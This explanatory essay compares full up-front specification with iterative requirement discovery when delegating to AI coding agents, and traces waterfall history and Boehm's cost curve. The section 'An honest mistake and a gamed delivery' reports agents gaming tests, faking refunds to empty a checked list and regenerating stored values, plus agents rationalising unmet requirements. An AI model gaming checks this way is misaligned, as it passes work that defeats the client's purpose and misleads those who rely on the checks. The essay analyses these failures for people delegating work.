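# Specifying Work in Advance or Discovering Requirements by Iteration When Delegating to AI Agents

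## Two ways to tell an agent what to build

An AI agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises work over many steps with little human intervention. The client, meaning the person or organisation that delegates the work and whose need it must meet, can tell an agent what to build in two ways. Up-front specification means stating the requirements as fully as possible before building starts. Iterative discovery means starting with a partial request and finding the remaining requirements by trying successive versions. Software engineers argued over this choice for decades, when each version took a team weeks or months. The argument has reopened because coding agents can produce a version in minutes or hours, though judging it still takes human time.

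### A request and what it leaves out

Suppose a client who sells event tickets asks an agent for "a tool that refunds cancelled event bookings". The request leaves out three things: the tool must never refund the same booking twice, a person must approve any large refund before it is sent, and some events follow a different refund policy. The client would confirm all three if asked, but may not think of any of them while typing the request.

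Each of the three is a requirement, meaning something the finished work must do or respect, whether or not anyone has stated it. The specification is the set of stated requirements, given as prose, examples or tests. The agent builds to it, and the client judges the work against it. In this case it is seven words long. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction but calls what people want "intent" and what someone has written down "requirements".

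They list four ways the written version can fall short. It can omit something, as the request omits the approval rule. It can be ambiguous, since "cancelled" may mean cancelled by the customer or by the organiser. Two requirements can conflict, as quick payment and human approval do until someone ranks them. And a rule that was once right can go out of date. If the task is narrow enough, the written version can capture everything the client wants. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that only has to output the sum of two inputs modulo 256. One line of arithmetic covers every possible input, although a limit on the circuit's power consumption would need another line. No single line could cover a refund tool, which deals with customers, banks and event organisers.

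An increment is a working addition to the product that the builder delivers and the client judges before anyone begins the next one. For example, the builder might deliver refunds for single tickets first, then refunds for group bookings. An acceptance test is a check, agreed with the client, that decides whether the client accepts delivered work. According to the Agile Alliance's *Agile Glossary*, it generally takes the form of an example or a usage scenario. One such test would run the refund tool on a booking that has already been refunded and confirm that no money moves. A regression is the failure, after a later change, of behaviour that used to work. If the client later asks for a separate festival policy, and the agent loses the check for earlier refunds while rewriting the calculation, the resulting double refunds are a regression.

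### Stating requirements and showing results

Discussions of this choice mostly use two labels, "waterfall" and "agile." A waterfall project finishes each phase (requirements, design, building, testing) before starting the next, while an agile project proceeds in short cycles with frequent revision. Both labels combine the question of when the client states the requirements with the separate question of when the client sees working results. Agile practitioners make finer distinctions. Mountain Goat Software, an agile training company, distinguishes building a product in useful pieces from improving it through repeated feedback, and the Agile Alliance's *Iterative Development* entry allows for teams that improve a product through feedback without building it in pieces.

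In the 1990s, the US Department of Defense separated the question of when to define requirements from the question of how many versions to build, in a software standard called *MIL-STD-498*. Its appendix *Guidance on Program Strategies, Tailoring, and Build Planning* describes three strategies. Under "grand design", developers determine the needs, define the requirements, and then design, build, test and deliver once. Under the "incremental" strategy, they also define the requirements first, but build the system in a sequence of partial versions. Under the "evolutionary" strategy, they also build in a sequence, but refine the requirements with each version because nobody fully understands the need at the start. The two popular labels obscure the incremental strategy. In the appendix's sample plan, a complete system specification already exists, and selected users still receive two prototypes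 before the full release.

The standard has no specific name for a fourth combination, open requirements with a single delivery, and leaves it to a catch-all called "other". A client can easily produce this combination with an agent by typing a short request, going away and coming back to a finished product.

| | One finished delivery | Working versions along the way |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirements stated first** | Grand design: the client writes down every refund rule and waits for the complete tool | Incremental: the client writes down every rule, then receives single-ticket refunds, then group bookings |
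| **Requirements left open** | Unnamed: the client types seven words and receives a complete tool | Evolutionary: the client types seven words, tries a first version and adds rules |

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured how agents perform in that fourth position. They built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which paid the freelancer at least $4,000, and counted a task as passed only if the software met every acceptance test. With an incomplete request, some project files and no contact with the client, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6 tasks. It passed 49 when it could question a simulated client before it started building, and 75 when it had complete requirements from the start. A second model, GLM-5.3 Flash, passed 5, 39 and 71 under the same conditions. All three conditions ended in a single delivery, so the comparison measures the benefit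 of stating the requirements, but not how much of that benefit a client could have recovered by looking at intermediate versions.

### An honest mistake and a gamed delivery

The refund tool can go wrong in ways that look alike to a busy client. Suppose the agent finds ticket prices in the database but no refund policy, and the request doesn't give one either. The agent reasonably guesses that customers should get the full price back for every cancelled booking, and builds the tool that way. This is correct for most events, but if a festival's terms return only half the price, the tool overpays every customer who cancels.

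An agent can also make an honest mistake by adding a rule nobody wanted. Krentsel and colleagues mention an agent that invents a rule for silently dropping duplicate refund requests. This sounds similar to the client's own unstated rule against double refunds, but it also discards the second request from a customer whose first refund payment failed.

Suppose the client supplies an acceptance test requiring the list of cancelled bookings awaiting a refund to be empty after the tool has run. In the test environment, the payment service rejects the agent's calls, so the agent changes the tool to mark every booking "refunded" without sending any money. The list is now empty and the test passes. This is specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated criterion in a way that defeats its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares it to the story of King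 Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that his food did too. When the criterion is a score or a reward, researchers call the same behaviour reward hacking.

Krentsel and colleagues report a case in which an agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps values under names and returns them on request. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test. But the benchmark had filled the store with predictable values, and the new version regenerated them on demand instead of storing them. The researchers admit that nobody, themselves included, had written down that a store must keep what its users put in it.

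The two failures differ in what the criterion favours, not in motive. Gaming, as Krentsel and colleagues stress, needs neither deception nor any intent to evade a check. Paying full price for festival tickets gains the agent nothing, and a client who tries one festival booking will see the wrong amount. The faked refund, however, exists because it passes the check the client relies on.

Some failures fit neither description. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied agents that consider a choice that meets a stated requirement, then justify one that does not. In one task, a function had to repair a record's failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning the fields that were already correct. The agent first planned to apply new data only to the failed fields, which would have met the requirement. It then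 switched to merging all the data, to keep an error message that the task had not asked it to keep. In its reasoning, it called the result "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

Wang and Zhang sort the excuses into four types: the agent interprets the requirement differently, assumes that an awkward case will not arise, settles for a weaker version, or gives up the requirement in favor of another that seems to conflict with it. A client who stated the rule against double refunds could still receive a tool without the check if the agent concluded that nobody cancels the same booking twice.

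### The cheap-rework argument

Much of the case for planning first was that code was expensive to write. In *Writing code is cheap now*, the software developer Simon Willison recalls that most developers needed a full day or more to write a few hundred lines of clean, tested code, so teams designed, estimated and planned to spend that time well. The personal essay *When Code Becomes Cheaper Than Debugging* argues that because rebuilding now costs almost nothing, developers can build for present needs and regenerate the software when requirements change. The cheap-rework argument applies this reasoning to delegation, and uses six premises to conclude that a client can safely give an agent a loose specification.

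1. **Redoing the work costs little.** If the first refund tool is wrong, the agent builds another. The price per attempt can be very low: in one of Wang and Zhang's experiments an agent spent 64 cents per task on long programming jobs, though it completed only about 44% of them. The premise has to cover good code as well as new code, and in *Changes to Writing code is cheap now* (2026) Willison adds that good code remains significantly more expensive.

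2. **Working versions reveal requirements nobody stated.** Krentsel and colleagues imagine someone who sees the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Consultants already work this way. One practitioner quoted in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) builds a first working version on the spot while the client describes the problem, so that the client can grasp what is possible. The idea long predates agents. The National Academies' *Achieving Effective Acquisition of Information Technology in the Department of Defense* (2010) contains the judgement that setting requirements is the most difficult part of software development and needs iteration between designers and users.

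3. **Checking each version catches deliverables that meet the letter and miss the purpose.** Someone, or some test, must notice that the bookings marked "refunded" have no payments behind them.

4. **Someone who knows the need is available at every cycle.** The festival policy may live in the head of one events manager. That person has to look at the versions as they arrive, or answer when the agent asks.

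5. **Faults that slip through do not build up.** A missing check for earlier refunds must stay as easy to find and repair after twenty further increments as it was after the first.

6. **A faulty version does no lasting harm before someone catches it.** Either the tool handles no real money until the client has judged it, or the client can get the money back.

If all six premises hold, later cycles will supply whatever the request left out, with little effort and before any damage becomes permanent. The second and third premises are easy to confuse. The second concerns needs that the client discovers by using a version that works as described. The third concerns versions that only appear to work. A client could learn a great deal from ten prototypes and still accept a gamed one. If any premise is false, the general argument fails, but a narrower one may still hold, for instance that a loose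 specification is safe for a trial version that cannot make payments.

### What a colleague would have asked

The case against loose specifications begins with how agents and people respond to gaps. Given the same seven words, a developer in the client's company would probably ask what to do about bookings that already have a refund. An agent may silently adopt one plausible reading and build it, according to *CONTRA* (2026), a study of when coding agents should ask questions. Krentsel and colleagues attribute the difference to people's knowledge of the organisation, the context they share with the client, their experience of systems in use, and their engineering common sense. Agents have broad knowledge from training and can pick up some local context, but a client cannot count on them to use what they know where the specification has a gap.

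In *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, Breaux and Singhal (2026) argue that agile teams could manage with thin documentation because skilled developers discovered missing requirements while writing code. For example, a developer who connects a program to an audio library learns that the library accepts only certain sampling rates, and deals with it. When an agent writes the code, no person makes these discoveries along the way, so the missing requirements are found later, in testing. Breaux and Singhal therefore expect a return to more planning. If they are right, the record of agile projects is weaker support than it seems for the argument that rework takes little effort, because those projects had developers who noticed gaps in every cycle.

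Fast building also spreads a misreading further. *SDAD* (2026) proposes spec-driven development, in which coding agents work from a written specification file. It grants that fast building largely removes one old objection to planning, that specifications go out of date before anyone finishes the software. But a single vague requirement can produce inconsistent edits across many files. For example, the payment code might treat "cancelled" as the customer's decision while the monthly report treats it as the organiser's.

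Human colleagues also make silent choices. Breaux and Singhal acknowledge that developers often filled gaps in the code without recording what they had decided. Agents can also ask questions. All nine models that Li and colleagues tested questioned the simulated client before building, but their instructions told them to. When quizzed afterwards, the models still got between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed wrong, depending on the model. In the real conversations between human clients and freelancers behind the benchmark, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came out in the first quarter of the exchange.

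Breaux and Singhal also expect cheap prototypes to help clients see what they want. The two sides disagree about how much it matters that the agent never asked the question. On the cheap-rework view, the client loses a few minutes, because they will see the double refund in the first version and say so. But the client has to try refunding the same booking twice to see it, and a client who had thought of that would probably have put it in the request.

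## The 1970 paper behind the waterfall model

Most accounts trace the waterfall model to *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970), a short conference paper by Winston Royce, an engineer at the US defence contractor TRW who had spent nine years on software for spacecraft missions. Royce wanted developers to settle the requirements early and write them down at great length, but he also warned that a team following the simple sequence of steps would learn of its worst mistakes too late. The paper therefore fits neither the account of opponents of up-front specification, who often treat it as the origin of the method they reject, nor that of some agile writers, who claim Royce as an early ally.

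### Seven steps and a warning

Royce's first diagram has only two boxes, analysis and coding, which he considers enough when the program is small and the people who wrote it will also run it. For a large system with an outside customer, the next diagram has seven boxes, which descend across the page like a cascade: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing and operations. Analysis here means working out the calculations, such as a spacecraft's orbit. Program design includes dividing the computer's memory and running time among the parts of the program. Royce expected customers to resist paying for the extra steps and developers to resist carrying them out, so managers would have to persuade both groups and then hold the developers to the plan.

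Another diagram adds arrows between neighbouring steps. A designer who runs into trouble can go back one step and keep the earlier work. Royce's caption begins with "Hopefully", because the arrangement works only if going back one step is enough to fix every problem.

Royce then writes that he believes in the concept, but that the implementation "is risky and invites failure". Testing comes near the end, and it is the first time anyone observes the program's speed, storage and data transfers instead of calculating them. If the program is too slow or too large for the machine, a small patch will not help. The team has to redesign the program, and the new design may conflict with the software requirements, which then have to change too. Royce writes that the project could overrun its schedule or budget by up to 100 percent.

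Two paragraphs later, Royce calls the approach "fundamentally sound" and offers five additions to remove most of the risk. Anyone who quotes only the warning misrepresents him, as Laurent Bossavit points out in *Who's Afraid of The Big Bad Waterfall?*, a chapter of a book on Leanpub. Bossavit thinks the warning concerns the diagram without return arrows, but the captions suggest that Royce was criticising the hope that going back one step would be enough. Under the diagram that illustrates the problem, he writes that the iterations are "never confined to the successive steps".

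### Five remedies and a great deal of paper

Royce places a preliminary program design before the analysis to find such trouble sooner. Designers allocate memory and running time "even at the risk of being wrong", and the analysts have to work within those limits. If the computer cannot do everything the customer wants, the team finds out while the requirements and the design are still easy to revise.

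Royce also asks for much more documentation than most programmers would write on their own. His first rule of management is "ruthless enforcement of documentation requirements". For $5 million of hardware he would expect a 30-page specification, and for $5 million of software, 1,500 pages. If he reviewed a project and found its documents in serious default, he would recommend replacing the managers and stopping all other work until the documents were acceptable. He argues that designers who have to write a decision down must commit to it, and cannot keep reporting month after month that the work is 90 percent finished. Documentation also lets testers find a mistake without relying on the person who made it, and lets people who did not build the system operate and change it.

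Agile writers quote Royce's "do it twice" remedy most often. When a program is the first of its kind, Royce wants the customer to receive the second version. A 30-month project might spend ten months on a pilot, and a 12-month project might spend three. The pilot lets the team measure timing and storage instead of relying on human judgment, which Royce considered "invariably and seriously optimistic" in program design.

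For testing, he wants specialists to do much of the work, a second person to read every piece of analysis and code, and someone to test every logical path at least once. He advises against using the computer to catch simple slips such as a dropped minus sign, because computer time costs too much. Finally, he wants the customer to take part formally at three points between the requirements and final delivery. He observes that people interpret a design differently even after they have agreed on it.

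All of this cost extra money. Royce justified the expense by saying that in his experience the simpler method had never worked on a large project, and that recovering from failure cost far more than the additions. He gave no project data.

The pilot comes closest to agile practice, but Royce uses it to study how the program performs. In later experiments on prototyping, researchers examined whether a trial version also shows customers what they want. Bossavit notes that the pilot repeats only the steps after the requirements, and concludes that Royce never allowed the requirements to be revisited. That goes slightly too far, since the preliminary design is partly meant to let the team do so. Still, Royce planned to define the requirements first and deliver once, a strategy later called grand design in MIL-STD-498.

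### From an air-defence system to a military standard

Herbert Benington had already described a similar sequence in *Production of Large Computer Programs* (1956). The paper set out nine phases that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used to write large control programs, chiefly for the American air-defence system SAGE. They ran from an operational plan through three levels of specification to coding, followed by four stages of testing and evaluation. Benington wrote that coding would ideally be a mechanical translation of the specifications, but in practice it exposed inconsistencies, and the programmers had to revise the coding specifications and occasionally the operational ones.

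Benington's 1956 paper did not mention that the laboratory had built an experimental prototype of 35,000 instructions before starting on the full system. He added this in a foreword to a 1983 reprint, noting that twenty people had understood the prototype's performance in detail. He called it "terribly misleading and dangerous" to insist on precise specifications before anyone writes a line of code, and he considered the jump from the prototype to a program of more than 100,000 instructions the team's biggest mistake. In hindsight, 27 years later, he estimated that moving the prototype to the new computer and growing it from there would have halved the cost of the software. The prototype's omission from the 1956 paper helps to explain how the history became distorted. *Software Development Lifecycle Models* (Ruparelia, 2010) gives the usual account, in which Benington documents the stages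 and Royce adds the feedback.

Bell and Thayer, two of Royce's colleagues at TRW, first applied the word "waterfall" to his sequence in 1976, in *Software Requirements*. They called Royce's paper excellent and presented it as a plain-language explanation of an approach that military standards already prescribed. Their own data showed that a long specification could still contain many errors. In two reviews of a 2,500-page specification for a missile-defence system, reviewers found 972 separate problems, and the most common kind was an incorrect requirement. In a smaller exercise, students at the University of California, Los Angeles turned a one-paragraph request for a job-matching system into 48 pages of requirements. Students who then designed from those pages recorded 32 problems, and their instructor, Barry Boehm, estimated that there were more than 50.

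Bossavit traced citations and found that few people outside TRW cited Royce before 1987. That year Boehm, who had also worked at TRW, arranged for a leading software engineering conference to reprint the paper. Boehm had recently introduced the spiral model, in which a team works in repeated cycles and deals with the greatest risks first. He described Royce's prototyping step as "compatible with" the waterfall model. Bossavit regards this as the point where authors began to separate Royce's own improvements from a crude waterfall, which gave newer methods something to improve on.

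The US Department of Defense had meanwhile issued a standard that many people blame for spreading the waterfall model. Under *Defense System Software Development*, known as DOD-STD-2167 (June 1985), a contractor had to define "a complete set" of requirements for each software item and present them at a formal review. Once the contracting agency approved them, they became a baseline, a fixed version that could be changed only with approval. Design, coding and testing followed, with further reviews and documents.

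Hardly anyone outside TRW was citing Royce in 1985, so there is little reason to think that the people who wrote that year's standard relied on him, let alone that they read him carelessly and copied the wrong diagram, as a popular explanation claims. The standard also allowed more than one pass, describing software development as "usually an iterative process". Contractors could have several iterations under way at once, each producing a different version, and the phases within an iteration would typically overlap.

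This text contradicts part of the best-known history of the subject, Larman and Basili's *Iterative and Incremental Development* (2003), which states that the standard required a strict single-pass waterfall. The paper also reports that the standard's principal creator expressed regret in a conversation and said he had not heard of iterative development at the time. His claim is hard to reconcile with a clause that names the "incremental build" approach, though someone else may have drafted it.

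The required documents and reviews still pushed contractors towards specifying everything first. In 1987 a Defense Science Board task force under the computer scientist Frederick Brooks criticised a draft revision for reinforcing a "document-driven, specify-then-build approach". The final revision, DOD-STD-2167A (February 1988), let contractors choose their method and mentioned rapid prototyping as an example. But it kept the formal reviews, and according to Larman and Basili, many readers still saw a preference for waterfall in it. When MIL-STD-498 replaced it in 1994, the Department of Defense listed better compatibility with incremental and evolutionary development among the changes.

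### Iterative projects before the Agile Manifesto

By the late 1990s, advocates of iterative methods were saying that Royce had been misunderstood. *Iterative and Incremental Development*, a 1999 column in the magazine C++ Report, suggested that "pointy haired managers" had ignored Royce's words and used one or two of his illustrations to promote finishing analysis before design and design before coding. In February 2001, 17 specialists in lightweight methods met in Utah and wrote the *Manifesto for Agile Software Development*. They valued working software over comprehensive documentation, and responding to change over following a plan, though they saw value in documents and plans too. The Manifesto doesn't mention Royce or the waterfall, but the waterfall became the standard contrast when people explained agile.

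Larman and Basili contributed to the friendlier view of Royce. They quote his son Walker, who helped to develop iterative methods in the 1990s, as saying that his father was "always a proponent of iterative, incremental, evolutionary development" and had written within the limits of government contracts. Walker may be right about his father's opinions, but they are hard to find in the 1970 paper, where Royce asks for 1,500 pages of specification. Larman and Basili see only hints of iteration in it.

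Their stronger contribution is a list of projects that worked in iterations long before 2001. Programmers on Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space, worked in half-day cycles and wrote tests before each small addition. In 1972, IBM began building the command system for the first Trident submarine, which had more than a million lines of code, in four iterations of about six months each. It faced a $100,000 penalty for each day of delay. IBM later delivered a US Navy helicopter system in 45 monthly increments over four years. IBM's Harlan Mills wrote that every increment was on time and under budget.

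The primary flight software for the space shuttle went through 17 iterations in 31 months between 1977 and 1980, because the requirements kept changing. Its developers described this almost apologetically. They regarded the waterfall as the ideal and said they had applied it to small pieces of the software in turn.

Project Mercury's programmers came together in 1958, two years after Benington's paper and 12 years before Royce's, so software teams were already working in iterations when Royce wrote. The cases are weaker evidence that iteration works better, because Larman and Basili favoured iterative methods and chose mostly successes, and some of the praise comes from the contractors. Several of the projects also began with a large specification, including Trident and the $100 million missile-defence system that TRW built in five iterations. In the terms of MIL-STD-498, such projects were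 closer to incremental than to evolutionary development. They are better evidence for building working versions early than for leaving the requirements open.

### Contracts and daily practice

If so many large projects iterated, perhaps nobody ever followed a strict waterfall. Bossavit quotes a 2003 web essay that makes this claim and calls the waterfall a straw man that no competent expert ever favoured. Some evidence from the period supports this. Bell and Thayer wrote in 1976 that few projects fitted the scheme neatly, and that programmers on a typical project decided requirements as they went along and told one another informally. In the 1980s Bill Curtis and colleagues studied 19 large projects and concluded that the waterfall met managers' need for accountability but did not describe how successful projects ran.

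Buyers, however, did organise purchases around it. Brooks wrote in 1986 that much software acquisition assumed a customer could specify a satisfactory system in advance, get bids, have it built and install it. Benington complained in 1983 that many government procurement documents treated software as if it were manufactured like spacecraft or boots. Developers did not always work the way the contract required. According to Larman and Basili, an air-defence project that ran from 1977 to 1980 was supposed to fit the Pentagon's single-pass standards, with integration and testing at the end, but the team built the software in increments because the prescribed sequence was unrealistic.

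Other projects seem to have actually followed the sequence. Larman and Basili describe a Canadian air traffic control system and a Singapore logistics system that nearly failed under a waterfall process before their teams switched to iterations. They also cite a 1999 review of defence projects worth $37 billion, which found that 75% had failed or gone unused. They blame the single-pass model, but the figures include no comparison with similar projects that iterated. Phased work was certainly common. Zelkowitz (1988) reported that NASA and most commercial developers divided their work into six activities, each with its own end product, although a team can do that and still repeat the activities.

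Surveys from the agile era have the same limitation. *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model* (Saravanos, 2025) cites a 2020 Project Management Institute survey in which 56% of organisations still used traditional approaches, a category that includes several structured methods besides the waterfall. The claim that nobody practised strict waterfall is therefore too strong, though strict waterfall was probably more common in contracts and progress reports than in programmers' daily work.

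### What a team can know before it builds

Royce and his critics agreed that a team can learn some things only by building, but they differed over which. Royce was thinking mainly of the machine's timing and storage, which he considered impossible to analyse precisely, so he prescribed a pilot version. He relied on written requirements and formal reviews to establish the customer's needs. In 1986 David Parnas and Paul Clements argued that needs are just as hard to settle in advance, because users seldom know exactly what they want and many details emerge only well into the programming. They still regarded full advance specification as the ideal.

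Bell and Thayer's findings support both specifying in advance and iterating. Their reviewers caught hundreds of faulty requirements by reading documents, long before the system went into operation. But developers often noticed a deficiency only when they tried to design something that met the requirement.

How late feedback arrives is separate from how much the client specifies in advance. On Royce's 30-month project, the team would measure a pilot after about ten months, and the customer would formally review progress but take delivery only at the end. The Trident team also specified a great deal in advance, but it integrated all its software into a working system about every six months. People who say that specification files for coding agents revive the waterfall model often fail to distinguish detailed specification from late feedback.

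With the refund tool, a client could settle the rule about human approval in a conversation before any building starts. The client would need a running version to find out whether the payment service will accept the tool's calls, and an agent may supply one within the hour. But a client who types a seven-word request and comes back only for the finished product has given the agent the "free rein between requirement definition and operation" that Royce warned customers against giving a contractor.

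## What late changes cost when building is cheap

Royce gave no data to show that his extra steps were worth their cost, but Barry Boehm published some. His chart plots the cost of correcting a mistake against the phase in which someone finds it. The line rises steeply, and engineers have long cited it as a reason to settle requirements early. The cheap-rework argument holds only if the line is nearly flat, because its first premise is that redoing the work costs little.

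### Boehm's rising curve

Boehm took his data from TRW, IBM, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs. In *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, Boehm (1983) attributed the rise in cost to the amount of finished work that depends on an early decision. Suppose the ticket seller's developers misread the word "cancelled" in the client's request. If someone notices while the requirement exists only on paper, they change one sentence. After delivery, they have to change the refund calculation, the monthly report, the tests and the staff manual, and then retest the tool.

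*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) reproduces two versions of the chart from Boehm's 1981 textbook. In one, a correction costs about 40 times as much during acceptance testing as during work on the requirements. In the other, the cost rises 100-fold before delivery on large projects and less steeply on small ones.

Boehm later narrowed the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than during requirements and design. They added "often" partly because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to 5 to 1. For such systems they recommended a less formal process of continuous prototyping. They also thought good architecture, meaning how developers divide a program into parts and connect them, could hold costs down even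 on large critical systems by confining most corrections to one small part.

In a 2010 chapter, *Architecting: How Much and When?*, Boehm used a cost model fitted to 161 projects to estimate the share of the schedule that a team should spend on early architecture and on resolving risks. The best share was about 5% for a program of 10,000 lines, 20% for 100,000 lines and 37% for 10 million lines. A team that spends less loses more time to rework than it saves. Boehm expected rapidly changing requirements to lower the best share and high safety stakes to raise it. People wrote the code on all of these projects, so the percentages may not hold for agents. The refund tool would be a small program anyway, so even by Boehm's figures the client has little reason to plan for long.

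Late changes can also require users to change their habits, which faster coding doesn't make easier. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, observed that people who use a first version develop ways of working around its faults, and that these habits are extremely hard to change. For example, events staff might correct the tool's festival refunds by hand every Friday. An agent could fix the calculation in minutes, but the staff would have to know about the fix and stop correcting the refunds, or customers would again receive the wrong amount.

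The same paper reports that at one IBM software laboratory, the requirements of an average project changed by 25% during development, even though IBM set those requirements itself. A client who pays for a full specification should still expect to pay for some late changes.

### Practices that might flatten the curve

Kent Beck, who developed the agile method Extreme Programming, argued in *Extreme Programming Explained* (1999) that a team can stop the cost of a change from rising steeply over a project by keeping the design simple, automating its tests and continually improving the existing code. If a change costs about as much in the tenth month as in the first, the team can postpone decisions until it knows more.

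The Project Management Institute's *Disciplined Agile* guidance reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It accepts Boehm's curve but argues that teams can stay at its low-cost end. The more often they release, the sooner they find mistakes and the less the average change costs. The guidance regards automated tests as critical because they give developers quick feedback.

Menzies and colleagues found little data on whether agile methods achieve this. They mention one discouraging case, a three-year Extreme Programming project with 50 people and 500,000 lines of code. Its developers reported that rework became more expensive as the system grew, but exact figures are not available.

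### Weak sources and a large test

Laurent Bossavit, who traced the citations of Royce's paper, also looked for the data behind Boehm's curve. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) quotes him as saying the evidence "just isn't up to any reasonable standard of 'research.'" He objected that people had misinterpreted the few underlying studies, and that one of them had found a 2:1 ratio in the opposite direction.

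In another popular set of figures, from a textbook by Roger Pressman, an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. *Degrees of intellectual dishonesty* (2016), a blog post by Bossavit under the name Morendil, traces these figures to notes from a 1981 IBM training course. Later writers left out the textbook and credited IBM researchers directly, and a 2014 conference paper dated the research to 2009. A reader with long experience in the industry replied that internal reports from computer manufacturers had shown increases of the same order. Bossavit asked to see the reports and offered to correct his account.

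Menzies and colleagues also found that nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's textbook or related work. A 2004 NASA paper listed nine supposed studies of the effect, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and several of the others were invented examples. Because missing data cannot show that the curve is wrong, they ran their own test.

"Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?" examined 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers record their working time in minutes and coaches check the records. The paper tested for a "delayed issue effect", meaning that mistakes become much harder to resolve the longer they remain. It grouped mistakes by the phase in which developers made them, then compared how long developers took to find, fix and recheck them in each later phase.

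A typical requirements mistake took 13 minutes to resolve in a requirements review, 10 minutes when developers tested individual components, 33 minutes when they combined the components, and 24 minutes when they tested the whole system. Times varied so widely within each phase that the differences between phases were not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for mistakes from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes in a requirements review and 24 in component testing, and no increase in the data was close to 40-fold or 100-fold.

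That is strong evidence against a universal law, but a smaller rise may still exist. The slowest tenth of requirements fixes took at least 126 minutes during system testing, compared with at least 42 minutes during a requirements review. The typical project had six people, lasted two months and produced about 4,200 lines of code, so the study provides little evidence about very large systems. The teams also reviewed their work carefully and removed 44% of their defects before coding. Most importantly, the records end before delivery, while Boehm and Basili's ratio of 100 applies to problems found after delivery.

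In Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021), software researcher Derek Jones fitted a curve to about 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project. Fixing time grew modestly, roughly with the square root of the number of phases between making a mistake and finding it, so a mistake found four phases later would take about twice as long to fix as one found in the next phase. Jones adds that finding mistakes early also takes effort, and that some people will try out software but will not read a requirements document.

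The cost of a fix may depend more on where the software runs than on the project phase. In a 2018 message to a mailing list on system safety, *Another question*, Jones suggested that faults are generally cheap to fix when the code is cheap to run, but can be very expensive to fix when the work needs costly hardware or when a lot of equipment is already in the field. A refund tool on the client's own server is cheap to change in this sense, but changing it does not recover money it has already paid out.

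### A simple cost model

Agents mainly reduce the cost of acting on feedback. Mountain Goat Software's *The Cost of Change Curve Is Outdated* concludes that requirements no longer have to be perfect, only easy to revise, but acknowledges that understanding users is as hard as before. A simple model, using illustrative numbers rather than project data, shows how much that difficulty matters.

Call each version that someone builds and evaluates a round. Then:

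**Total hours = specifying time + rounds × (building time + evaluating time)**

Suppose a full specification takes 20 hours to write and the work then needs 1.5 rounds on average. A loose specification takes 2 hours, and the work needs 4 rounds. The totals are:

| Hours per round | Full specification | Loose specification |
|---|---:|---:|
| People build for 80 hours; evaluation takes 2 | 143 | 330 |
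| An agent builds for 0.2 hours; evaluation takes 2 | 23.3 | 10.8 |
| An agent builds for 0.2 hours; evaluation takes 10 | 35.3 | 42.8 |

When people build the software, the full specification saves 187 hours. This figure overstates the advantage because the model includes a complete rebuild in every round. If each later round took 20 hours of building instead of 80, the full specification would still take less time, at 113 hours compared with 150.

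When an agent does the building and evaluation is quick, the loose specification takes less than half as long as the full one. An events manager might need two hours to try a few dozen bookings. But if an accountant also has to compare every refund with the bank's records, and several organisers have to confirm their own policies, evaluation could take ten hours per round. The full specification is then faster again, even though building still takes almost no time.

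The full specification takes 18 extra hours to write and saves 2.5 rounds, so it saves time overall when a round takes more than 18 ÷ 2.5 = 7.2 hours. Building takes 0.2 hours of each round, which puts the break-even point at 7 hours of evaluation per round. If the agent built instantly, that point would rise only to 7.2 hours, so faster agents would do little more to strengthen the case for loose specifications.

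The totals so far apply only if the client eventually accepts a correct version. To allow for mistakes, we can add an expected loss to each total, which is the probability that the client accepts wrong work multiplied by the resulting loss. Suppose evaluation takes two hours, and a wrong refund tool would lead to lost money and repairs equivalent to 200 hours. If the client accepts wrong work 5% of the time with a full specification and 15% of the time with a loose one, the expected losses are 10 and 30 hours. The totals become 33.3 and 40.8 hours, so the loose specification no longer has an advantage.

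The probabilities could also be reversed, because four rounds give the client more chances to notice a fault, and a long specification can contain a wrong rule that nobody questions. Swapping the two percentages in the case with ten hours of evaluation gives totals of 65.3 hours for the full specification and 52.8 for the loose one. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether repeated rounds help the client find wrong work or only give the agent more chances to produce wrong work that looks right.

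### Three days in St. Gallen

A project at the University of St. Gallen comes close to the model's case in which building takes little effort and evaluation is quick. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a system for grading written exams. A language model proposes a score and a reason for each answer, and the teacher accepts or changes it. Weber directed an AI coding assistant and wrote no code by hand. After three working days she had a first system, with 415 automated tests, and she used it to grade a real exam with 27 students and 324 answers.

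She and her co-authors divide requirements into two kinds. Knowable requirements are ones that someone can state before building, such as the rule that the system must never record a score until the teacher has acted. Weber wrote such rules down first and turned them into tests. Discoverable requirements become clear only when someone uses a running version. They regard the two kinds as ends of a scale, since one feature can contain both.

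On the third day, they came across a discoverable requirement in a report that teachers would use when discussing grades with students. The specification asked for a checkbox for each grading criterion. The assistant built the checkboxes and the report passed its tests, but students needed feedback they could read. Weber replaced the checkboxes over two revisions, ending with explanations drafted by AI, and each revision took minutes. The authors conclude that when a requirement is hard to put into words, building a version and reacting to it now takes less effort than specifying it.

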